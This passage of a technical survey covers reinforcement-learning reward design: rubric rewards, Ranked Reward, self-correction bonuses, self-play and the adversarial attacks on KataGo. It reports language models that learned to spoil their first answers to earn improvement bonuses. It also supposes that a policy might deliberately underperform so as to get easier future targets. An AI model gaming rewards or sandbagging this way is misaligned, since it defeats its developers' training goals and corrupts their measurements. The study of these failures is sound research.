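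The criteria can also drift toward whatever the policy already does. To prevent this, Fan and Yoon let revisions clarify a criterion's wording but not change what it requires. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* suggests keeping core criteria, such as factual accuracy and safety, stable while the detailed criteria change.

### Scoring a random part of a fixed rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the rubric fixed but ignore a random 30% or 50% of its criteria at each step. They grade all the answers in a group on the same subset, so the scores remain comparable. This is meant to stop a trick that satisfies one criterion from earning reward at every step.

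GPT-4o-mini judged responses during training, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, tracked quality on prompts from other datasets. With the full rubric, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. The same rise and fall occurs with reward models. With half the criteria ignored, the score averaged 57.4% over the last 200 steps, compared with 50.4% for the full rubric. The corresponding averages on medical questions were 30.1% and 28.2%.

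Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it, which fits the method's mathematics. Yang and colleagues show that, before standardization, ignoring random criteria changes the average advantage only by a constant factor. A trick that raises reward under the full rubric therefore still raises it on average, with more noise. Stopping near step 200 would have given a better policy than either version's final one, but finding that point required the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much.

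Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that takes fewer resources. They have the policy write answers after seeing the rubric, then measure how much the probability of those answers drops when the policy sees only the prompt. This drop shrinks while the policy is learning what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' score, whereas the training reward kept rising until the end or close to it.

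### Penalties for exploits as they appear

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep a fixed reward model and change only what they subtract from it:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of active penalties the answer triggers)

Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers, looks for bad habits that training is reinforcing, and may propose one new penalty. The program retires a penalty when none of the sampled answers trigger it any more.

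They tested this on clinical counseling and creative writing, with an outside benchmark for each. Near the end of training, the counseling score was 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 without them, and the writing score was 60.8 versus 56.0. Without the penalties, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic." The best scores during training were also higher with the penalties, at 3.92 versus 3.69 for counseling and 62.1 versus 58.9 for writing, so the method did more than early stopping could have.

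The counseling runs also show the method's weakness. Without penalties, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With penalties, it grew similarly until one of them explicitly targeted that opening. Criteria drawn from the policy's own answers have the same limit, because nobody can write them until the exploit has appeared.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find exploits before training. One language model writes bad answers that pass every criterion, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. Another model then repairs the rubric. The two alternate for up to seven rounds, after which the rubric stays fixed. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 settings. The competing methods also wrote their rubrics before training, so it remains unknown whether repairing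 a rubric beforehand works better than rewriting it during training.

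## Beating one's own record: past games and first attempts

A developer can also reward improvement directly, by comparing each of a policy's scores with an earlier one. The earlier score may come from past episodes or from a first attempt at the same problem. Comparing with past episodes worked well in a packing task. Rewarding improvement over a first attempt is riskier, and in two studies it led models to do worse on the first attempt.

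### A packing agent against its last 250 scores

In two-player games such as chess and Go, a program can learn by playing itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is. A packing problem has no opponent, so *Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) used the learner's own recent scores instead.

Their agent places rectangles one at a time and tries to keep the box around them small. Its score is

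r = C* / C

where C is the width plus the height of the box and C* is the same sum for a square with the rectangles' total area. The researchers made each problem by cutting up a square, so a perfect packing with a score of 1 always exists. If the square measured 10 by 10 and the agent needs a box of 12 by 10, the score is 20/22, or 0.91. There is also a three-dimensional version.

Before each placement, a tree search tries out 300 continuations, guided by a neural network. The network learns to imitate the choices of the search and to predict the final reward. That reward is not the score itself. The program keeps the last 250 scores, finds the score T at a chosen percentile, and gives the agent

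z = +1 if r > T or r = 1

z = −1 if r < T

z = +1 or −1 at random if r = T and r < 1

Here is an example with a record of eight scores instead of 250. The 75th percentile is then the sixth score from the bottom.

| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Last eight scores | 0.77, 0.80, 0.83, 0.87, 0.87, 0.91, 0.91, 0.95 | 0.91, 0.91, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 1, 1 |
| Threshold T | 0.91 | 0.95 |
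| Reward for 0.91 | random | −1 |
| Reward for 0.95 | +1 | random |
| Reward for 1 | +1 | +1 |

Ties are common because the scores take few values. If a tie earned +1, matching the threshold would earn as much as beating it, and the agent would have no reason to improve. With the random draw, a tie earns 0 on average and a win earns 1. A fixed reward of 0 for ties would give the same average reward with less noise.

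The exception for a perfect score gives training an absolute end point. Once most recent packings are perfect, T is 1 and no score can exceed it. Perfect packings would then keep earning +1 or −1 at random, but the exception guarantees them +1, so the reward no longer favors one perfect packing over another.

The exception works only if the maximum score is known and reachable. If a set of rectangles cannot fill a square, no packing scores 1, so the exception never applies. *Tackling Morpion Solitaire with AlphaZero-like Ranked Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the same formula to a pencil-and-paper game but omits the exception, so an agent that keeps repeating its best result gets a random reward, however good that result is.

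Until perfect packings become common, the average reward measures progress as poorly as a win rate within a group does. With the threshold at the 75th percentile, an agent whose scores have stopped rising wins about a quarter of its games and averages a reward of about −0.5, whether it packs well or badly.

### What the ranking changed

Laterre and colleagues tested ranked versions with thresholds at the 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles against an unranked version that learned from the raw score. On problems with ten items, all three ranked versions learned faster and scored higher in training than the unranked one, and the 75th percentile did best. On larger problems, the 50th percentile did best. The table shows the trained networks' mean scores on three-dimensional problems when playing without tree search.

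| Reward | 10 items | 20 items | 30 items | 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.770 | 0.762 |
| 50th percentile | 0.902 | 0.850 | 0.844 | 0.838 |
| 75th percentile | 0.903 | 0.840 | 0.815 | 0.816 |
| 90th percentile | 0.871 | 0.832 | 0.815 | 0.817 |

In two dimensions, the same test gives much weaker support. The 50th percentile beat the raw score by 0.015 with ten items but only tied with it with 50 items, and the 75th percentile scored below the raw score at every size.

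Learning is faster partly because ranking magnifies small differences. In two dimensions, a perfect packing scores 1 and the next best about 0.96. These raw rewards are nearly equal, but ranking can turn them into +1 and −1. Magnifying differences is less risky here than in GRPO's division by a small standard deviation, because the packing score measures the size of the box exactly and has no reward-model errors to magnify.

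The percentile determines how selective the reward is. At the 50th percentile, half of all games count as wins, including many mediocre ones. At the 75th, only the best quarter do. At the 90th, the agent wins few games early on, and Laterre and colleagues suggest that learning suffers when even playing much better than usual rarely earns a win.

Beating a threshold is also a different goal from getting a high average score. Suppose T is 0.91. A cautious strategy that always scores 0.91 ties every game and earns 0 on average. A risky strategy that scores 0.95 in 60% of games and 0.77 in the rest earns 0.2 on average, although its mean score is only 0.88. Ranked Reward therefore favors the risky strategy. That may suit packing, where the user can run the program several times and keep the smallest box, but it would be a poor choice for a task where every failure does harm.

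### Hard problems mistaken for bad play

The threshold is the same for every problem, but some problems are harder. If the best possible packing of one set of items scores 0.87 and T is 0.91, even flawless play earns −1, while careless play on an easy set may earn +1. Laterre and colleagues point out that this makes the reward noisy. A fixed threshold also gives no signal on problems where every packing the agent could find earns the same reward.

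Laterre and colleagues propose letting the agent play the same problem several times, with some randomness, and ranking those results against each other. This brought no further gain in their packing experiments, probably because the problems were all about equally hard, but they still recommend it where difficulty varies widely. GRPO later applied much the same idea to groups of answers to one prompt.

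*Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems* (2023) makes the same criticism of thresholds built from past scores. Its agent instead competes with an earlier version of its own policy, so both face the same problem.

### Rewarding a second attempt for beating the first

Comparing two attempts at the same problem removes the effect of differences in difficulty. Researchers have used this comparison to teach language models to correct themselves, which many do badly. On the MATH benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 52.6% of problems correctly at the first attempt. When it was told that its solution might contain an error and tried again, its accuracy fell to 41.4%. It had changed 4.6% of all its answers from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong.

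Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them didn't grow. The model learned to give its best answer on the first attempt and repeat it on the second, which earns as much reward on the training problems as real correction.

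Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the program rewards only the second attempt, and a strong KL penalty keeps first attempts close to those of the original model. In the second stage it rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second attempt's reward:

bonus = c(r₂ − r₁)

The scores r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the constant c was 10. Correcting a wrong answer therefore earns a bonus of 10, and changing a right answer to a wrong one brings a penalty of 10.

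| Training | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the rest of the method. The bonus added 1.8 points, or nine of the 500 test problems. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, SCoRe raised second-attempt accuracy from 56.7% to 64.6%, while first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%.

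### When wrong-then-right pays best

The bonus looks dangerous, because a model can earn it only after a wrong first answer. Whether this matters depends on which rewards the program credits to the first attempt. If it credits the first attempt with everything, the total is

r₁ + r₂ + c(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − c) r₁ + (1 + c) r₂

With c above 1, the weight on r₁ is negative, so a right first answer lowers the total.

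| First answer | Second answer | Total | With c = 0.5 | With c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| wrong | right | 1 + c | 1.5 | 11 |
| right | wrong | 1 − c | 0.5 | −9 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both attempts shared a bonus for improvement, a model that knows the answer would get the most reward by answering wrongly first and then correcting itself. SCoRe avoids this by giving the first attempt only its own reward, r₁, and applying the bonus only to the second. A right answer is therefore always better on the first attempt.

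When the model writes its second answer, the first one is already part of the prompt, so nothing it writes can change r₁. The term −c·r₁ is a baseline, and by the baseline identity it leaves the expected update unchanged. The remaining term, c·r₂, makes a right second answer count 1 + c times as much, or 11 times in SCoRe. On average, the "progress" bonus therefore just weights the second attempt more heavily. Subtracting c·r₁ can still change how noisy the updates are. Training with 11 times the second reward and no subtraction would show whether that matters.

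Kumar and colleagues also tried adding 80% of the second attempt's reward, including the bonus, to the first attempt's reward, with c = 1. The weight on r₁ was then 1 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, whereas with c = 10 it would have been −7. With the weight still positive, the model did not sabotage its first answers but went back to repeating them.

### Models that spoiled their first answers

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, ran into the danger directly. They trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to write short programs in two attempts, scoring each attempt by the share of tests it passed. They credited both attempts with the same total:

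R = (r₂ − r₁) + w r₁

With w = 0, R depends only on the difference, which the models often learned to increase by making the first program worse. They didn't learn to correct themselves when w = 1, which makes R equal to r₂.

SCoRe's remedy, a strong KL penalty on the first attempt, failed in these small models, and the reward fell to zero. When Qwen2.5-1.5B's second program was wrong, it was nearly identical to the first 93% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Cho and colleagues think that because the two attempts were so similar, keeping the first from changing also kept the second from changing.

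With the final setting of w = 0.5, Qwen2.5-1.5B's first-attempt accuracy on the programming benchmark MBPP rose from 9.0% to 45.0%, and its second-attempt accuracy reached 54.2%. The first attempts did not collapse, but the formula still gives a reward of 1 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, and only 0.5 for two right answers.

The model's success rates may explain why it worked anyway. After training, the model kept 96% of its right first answers and fixed 20% of its wrong ones. If each program counts only as right or wrong, a right first answer earned an average of 0.96 − 0.5 = 0.46 and a wrong one 0.20. At the same rates with w = 0, a right first answer would earn −0.04 and a wrong one 0.20, so the model would gain by failing first. With w = 0.5, a model would still gain from planting bugs if it could fix them more than 46% of the time. Planted bugs are probably easier to fix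 than accidental ones, so the 20% repair rate may understate this risk.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw the same exploit with a much smaller bonus in *MM-ReCoder*. Their 7-billion-parameter model writes code to reproduce a picture of a chart. It then sees the chart its code produced, or the error message, and writes a second version. The main reward was the second version's score, between 0 and 1. In one run, they added 0.1 whenever the second score was higher than the first by any amount. GRPO credited the whole reward to both attempts.

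The table gives the scores out of 100, the share of charts that improved, and the share of second attempts that repeated the first.

| Training | First score | Second score | Improved | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| Final score and bonus | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| Final score, bonus and half the first score | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 55.6% |
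| Shared first attempt | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Shared first attempt, then final score only | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 21.6% |

With the bonus, the model learned to produce extremely poor first versions, and the share of them that ran at all fell from 91.8% to 64.5%. The share of charts that improved, 87.5%, would on its own have made the training look like a great success.

A bonus of 0.1 was enough because nothing else rewarded a good first version, so the model lost no reward by spoiling it as long as the second version was still good. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards probably also helped, since the bonus can dominate the advantages when the final scores in a group are close together.

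Adding half of the first score to the reward stopped the sabotage, but the model went back to repeating itself. In theory, milder sabotage could still raise the reward. A small flaw that lowered the first score by 0.02 would reduce the reward by 0.01 but earn the bonus of 0.1. The model didn't learn to do this, perhaps because it rarely changed its code and so rarely earned the bonus.

Tang and colleagues found a better remedy by changing how they sampled answers. For each chart, the model writes one first version and then eight second versions that all start from it. Training updates only the second versions. Because all eight share the same first score, measuring their improvement over it would not change their ranking, and the model cannot gain by lowering that score. A second stage then trains both attempts on the final score alone, with no bonus for improvement. This gave the best final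 score in the table.

A developer can also add the rewards for both attempts into one total and set them so that the maximum is no higher after a wrong first answer than after a right one. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained a model to give an answer, argue against it in a separate context, judge that argument, and then give a final answer. A right first answer earns 1, a right final answer 1, and a correct judgment 0.4, for a total of 2.4. A right final answer earns 2 if both the first answer and the objection to it were wrong, so the maximum after a wrong first answer is also 2.4. Any larger reward for recovering from a mistake would make that maximum the higher of the two. In their experiments, first-answer accuracy did not fall.

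They also tested a model trained with SCoRe, which gave up its correct answers about as often as the untrained model did when another model argued against them. Learning to revise its own first attempt evidently doesn't teach a model when to keep it.

### Why a past record is harder to exploit

Subtracting a record from past episodes only subtracts a baseline, so the expected update stays the same. With two attempts in one episode, however, both scores depend on the current parameters:

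∇E[r₂ − r₁] = ∇E[r₂] − ∇E[r₁]

The last term pushes the first score down, and Ranked Reward has no such term. Its threshold T changes the objective to the chance of beating T, but training treats T as given, and the agent can raise that chance only by packing better. The program adds each game's score to the record before computing T, so each game slightly influences its own target. The agent gains nothing from this, because lowering a score can never improve its rank.

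The difference depends on whether the update credits the earlier behavior with the later reward. With both SCoRe and the shared first attempt, the update doesn't assign that credit, so r₁ becomes a fixed record. The order of events doesn't explain the difference, since the first attempt is also in the past by the time the model writes the second.

### The ratchet effect

Economists have long known that people hold back when their targets rise with their performance. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyzes the common practice of basing future targets on current performance, which makes an enterprise weigh a higher reward now against a more ambitious target later. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar, 2013) gives the example of Soviet factories, whose targets rose in later years if they met the plan. Salespeople whose quotas follow their past sales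 face the same problem, as do workers who deliberately limit their output.

Suppose a worker's yearly bonus equals this year's output minus last year's. One more unit of output adds 1 to this year's bonus and takes 1 from next year's. If the worker values next year's money at a fraction δ of this year's, the extra unit is worth

1 − δ

The full incentive remains when δ = 0, but only a tenth remains when δ = 0.9, and the worker may then decide that the effort isn't worth it. The two-attempt reward r₂ − r₁ is a short version of the same problem, in which the first attempt gets full credit for what follows.

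The effect also requires an employer who cannot commit to future terms, because such a commitment would keep the standard fixed. Bhaskar mentions Lincoln Electric, which built a reputation for never cutting its pay per piece in response to what it learned from its workers' output.

The evidence on people is mixed. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in a laboratory experiment, but competition in the labor market nearly eliminated them. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of high-level managers based on nine annual surveys, confirms that companies raise targets after a good year. But the managers then found their next targets easier, and the study rejects the idea that rising targets undermined their incentives. The pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible.

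A learner will hold back in the same way only if its present scores affect its future targets, its objective includes rewards from those future episodes, and it discovers the connection by experience or reasoning. Ranked Reward meets only the first condition, because it trains the agent to win the current game and gives it no credit for making later games easier.

If training did give that credit, the incentive would appear. Suppose a packing agent can score 0.95 in any game but can never reach 1, and the threshold is the 75th percentile. If it always scores 0.95, the threshold is 0.95, every game is a tie, and it earns 0 on average. If it scores 0.80 in four games out of five and 0.95 in the fifth, the threshold falls to 0.80. The 0.95 game then beats the threshold, the others tie, and the average reward is 0.2. An agent that could reach a perfect score would have no reason to do this, because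 the exception guarantees it +1 in every game.

A developer could create this situation by accident, for example by treating a month of tasks as one long episode but resetting the target every day. A policy that already understood how training sets its targets, and preferred easier ones in future, might deliberately underperform even if no reward had taught it to.

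## Self-play in games

Ranked Reward imitates self-play, in which the learner's opponent is a copy of itself. The rule for winning stays fixed, but the copy improves along with the learner, so a strategy that won early in training may lose later.

### Why an equal opponent helps

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain the benefit using Elo ratings, the scale on which chess and Go players compare their strength. In Elo's model, a player who leads by D points wins with probability

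P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. Its slope is proportional to P(1 − P), so a small gain in skill raises the win rate most when the players are equally skilled.

| Learner's lead | Win rate | Slope relative to an equal opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 400 | 91% | 33% |
| 800 | 99% | 4% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 0.4% |

A learner that plays a much weaker fixed opponent wins almost every game whatever it does, so the gradient vanishes. The gradient also vanishes if the opponent is much stronger, because the learner then loses every game, or if the learner is graded against a fixed pass mark that all its answers already meet. When the learner plays a copy of itself, its skill advantage stays at zero, where a small change in skill changes the win probability most.

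If Elo's model is correct, a change in play that improves the learner's chances against one opponent improves them against every opponent. Self-play and training against a fixed opponent therefore favor the same changes, and the choice of opponent affects only the strength of the training signal.

### Transitive and cyclic games

Self-play also assumes that a version that beats the last one will beat all the earlier ones. To see when this is true, let φ(v, w) be player v's win rate against player w minus one half. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive if every player has a rating f and

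φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

A single rating orders all the players if the win rate between two players rises with the difference in their ratings, as in Elo's model. A game is cyclic if every player's results average zero over all opponents, so that wins against some players always come with losses to others.

Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any two-player game in which both sides have the same options and one side's gain is the other's loss is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A and C are even. Subtracting 50% from each win rate gives φ values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0. Averaging each player's values over all three players, with 0 for a game against oneself, gives ratings of 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C.

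These ratings predict that A leads B by 0.1, B leads C by 0.1, and A leads C by 0.2. Subtracting the predictions from the actual results leaves a pure cycle in which A leads B, B leads C and C leads A, each by 0.2. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a game non-transitive if it contains three players like these, where A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C.

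Rock-paper-scissors has only the cyclic part. Suppose a learner trains each new version to beat the one before:

| Version | Move | Against the previous version | Against version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | | |
| 2 | Paper | Wins | Wins |
| 3 | Scissors | Wins | Loses |
| 4 | Rock | Wins | Ties |

Every new version beats its predecessor, but version 4 is the same as version 1, so the learner has made no overall progress even though the training record contains only wins.

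Training against all past versions slows the cycle. After one version of rock and one of paper, paper is still the best reply to the record of past versions, since it beats rock and ties with paper. Scissors becomes the better reply only when the record contains more than twice as much paper as rock. The learner keeps changing its move, but the record approaches an equal mixture of all three moves, which no opponent can beat on average.

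### Cycles in trained policies and human games

Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, tested several ways of choosing opponents in a ten-round game of rock-paper-scissors, where a policy could remember the last three rounds. They trained policies with PPO, saved 100 checkpoints of each, and had the checkpoints play one another.

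| Opponents during training | How the checkpoints did |
|---|---|
| Latest version only ("naive" self-play) | Beat the version just before, but alternately won and lost against others |
| Later half of the history | Tended to beat that half, but lost to versions just outside it |
| Whole history | Beat most earlier versions |

Drawing on the whole history but strongly favoring recent versions also led to cycles. The results come from one run per method, though Hernandez and colleagues describe the runs as typical.

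Naive self-play did better in comparisons between whole collections of checkpoints than in comparisons between single ones. Its collection was stronger than the others at first and about as strong later. This is because it soon included rock, paper and scissors players, and a mixture of those three can imitate almost any strategy in this game. Naive self-play can therefore find good strategies and still end with a poor policy.

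Chess is much less cyclic, but it does have some cycles. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, counted cycles of three at different skill levels in more than a billion online games between people. Cycles were most common at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, where most players are, and became rarer toward the top and the bottom. Sanjaya and colleagues think that cycles make it hard for these players to improve, although the overlap between common cycles and common ratings does not show this on its own. In their simulations of learning from past opponents, performance rose sharply once the pool of opponents was large enough.

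*ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) studied a more complicated game, simulated badminton, in which policies learned by playing single rallies against saved versions of themselves. For the first 3 million steps, they mainly played recent versions. Training then either continued this way or switched to a wider pool, with 70% of opponents drawn from across the training history and 10% following simple hand-written rules.

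Ding tested the policies against a fixed set of opponents, repeating the training five times. Ratings stopped rising at around 3 million steps when policies trained against recent opponents, and at 5 to 6 million when they trained against the wider pool. Later policies usually beat earlier ones, but some results depended on the opponent's style, and a policy that was strong against recent opponents could still be vulnerable to an older style. With 200 rallies per pairing, the margin of error was about 7 percentage points, so small exceptions may be due to chance. The test opponents were saved versions of policies from training, which may have favored policies trained against the wider pool.

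### Gates and leagues

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned Go without human games, trained on games that its best network so far played against itself. A new network took over that role only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best. If the games were independent, an equally strong network would have about a 2% chance of passing this test.

The test rejects bad updates but does not prevent cycles. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock beats its previous version every time, so it would always pass. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, dropped the test. It updated one network continuously, always used the latest version for self-play, and still became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go.

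AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a league of many players. In StarCraft II, both sides act at once and see only part of the map, so many strategies have a counter. The league kept frozen copies of past players. The main players played against both these copies and current players, and they played more games against opponents that often beat them. A player that forgot how to handle an old strategy therefore kept losing until it relearned.

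The league also trained exploiters, whose only task was to find weaknesses in other players. As Hernandez and colleagues point out, an exploiter does not have to be good against everyone, so it can specialize in a strategy that would fail against most opponents. The main players then have to learn to defend against that strategy.

OpenAI's team of agents for the video game Dota 2 reached superhuman level with a simpler mixture of opponents. According to Hernandez and colleagues, the team played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past versions.

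### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. The chess data suggest that cycles should be rare at such a high level. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for one by training a separate policy to beat KataGo:

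1. They froze KataGo and had the attacker play against it, learning only from the attacker's own moves.
2. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network but not see its parameters.
3. The attacker began against an early version of KataGo that played without search. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or one with more search.

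The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but a simple rule against early passing defeated it completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against KataGo with this rule in place. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. They call this a cyclic attack, which refers to the ring's shape, not to cycles among players. The table shows its results against the original KataGo. A "visit" is one step of KataGo's search before each move. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

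| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helped KataGo, but a single move at 10 million visits takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo, a superhuman program that beats those amateurs, so the three form a cycle. One co-author, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

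This failure came from a gap in the range of opponents KataGo had faced. It wasn't reward hacking, because winning is the true goal and the rules determine the winner exactly. In the games it lost, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. A copy with the same blind spot would be unlikely to exploit the mistake, so self-play provided little training signal to correct it.

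### What the defenses achieved

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker soon won almost no games against the new networks. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a variation of the same attack.

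Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later KataGo networks and tested two more defenses. The first was to alternate between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, over nine rounds. These attackers served much the same purpose as AlphaStar's exploiters. The second was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

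The table shows the results of newly trained attackers at high levels of search. The second figure for December 2023 comes from *Beyond the Board*, a shorter account of the same research.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
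| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows show that none of the defenses was sufficient, but they can't be used to rank the defenses because they involve different attackers with different amounts of training. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat nearly all the earlier attackers when it had some search. But Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker with less than 5% of the defended program's computation, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defense did make attacks harder. They also found a new weakness in the December 2023 network, which gave away two stones for no reason and then could not legally recapture. An attacker that exploited this weakness won 91% of games at 512 visits.

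Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the vulnerability, because the vision transformer lost to the same kind of attack. They consider self-play a likely cause, since an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration. This is an argument by elimination, and a more direct test would be to train an equally strong Go program in a league, or with a method that aims for an unbeatable mixture of strategies, and then attack it. They suggest both training methods for future work.

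### Go programs in 2026

The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so they don't show how well current versions of KataGo would resist. The Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026) describes an August livestream in which Ke Jie, winner of eight world titles, said that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing messy moves that look foolish. He said this works even after giving the program nine handicap stones. The method resembles the ring attack, but Ke was giving his expert opinion and not reporting a test of a particular network.

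In ordinary play, the best human player needs a head start against KataGo, whereas an expert who knew the attack could give KataGo a head start and still win. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo by two games to one, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, and Shin played the second game with a two-stone head start worth about 17 points. Shin won that game by 4.5 points, so KataGo made up roughly 12 points during play.

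### What a self-play rating measures

No single Elo rating fits the ring attacker's results. Its 97.3% win rate against KataGo would put it about 620 points above KataGo, but its losses to amateurs, who are far weaker than KataGo, would put it below them. An Elo rating predicts results only against opponents similar to those in the games used to calculate it.

A rating from games between successive versions is even less informative. If each version wins 76% of its games against the previous one, it gains 200 rating points, and ten such steps add 2,000. The newest version would then beat the first 99.999% of the time in a transitive game, but might lose to the first in a cyclic game. The games between successive versions look the same in both cases, so a developer has to play the newest version against the old ones to tell which case applies.

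A frozen pool of opponents gives an absolute measure. If w₁ to wₙ are saved players that never change, the score of policy v is

S(v) = [P(v beats w₁) + … + P(v beats wₙ)] / n

This score depends only on v, so it can rise when the policy improves, whereas a policy's win rate against itself is always 50%. In the badminton study, for example, Ding made the policy move to the center of the court after each shot instead of to the positions it had learned, and its rating against the frozen opponents fell from about 1683 to 1429.

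A player's score still depends on the choice of opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, paper scores 75% against a pool of rock and paper, counting a tie as half a win. Adding scissors to the pool lowers its score to 50%, and adding a second scissors player lowers it to 37.5%, although paper has not changed. Balduzzi and colleagues compare groups of players at equilibrium, where each group uses its best mixture of members, so a second copy of scissors makes no difference.

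A pool can also become too weak. Once a policy beats every member almost every time, further improvement barely changes its score. The developer can add stronger players but needs to keep some old ones so that scores from before and after the change remain comparable.

A frozen pool also doesn't reveal weaknesses that none of its members exploit. A pool of old KataGo networks would probably have missed the ring attack, because they all learned from similar games. Adding the known attackers helps only until the program has trained against them, as KataGo's first defense showed. A stricter test is to train a new attacker against each finished policy and record how much computation the attacker needs to win. Even this gives only a lower limit on how badly the policy can lose, because failing to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists.

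## Population-based training

Population-based training (PBT) trains many policies at once and regularly overwrites the weaker ones with copies of the stronger ones. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) to tune hyperparameters, the settings that developers normally choose before training. One example is the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

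### How the method works

Each learner repeats four steps:

1. It trains for a while with its own settings, using ordinary gradient updates.
2. The program measures its fitness, for example as its average score over the last ten games.
3. The program ranks all the learners. One in the bottom 20% discards its parameters and settings and copies those of a randomly chosen learner in the top 20%.
4. The program multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and training continues.

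At the end, the developer keeps the fittest learner.

The comparison is with contemporaries, and it never enters the gradient. Between copies, each learner follows its own reward as if it were alone.

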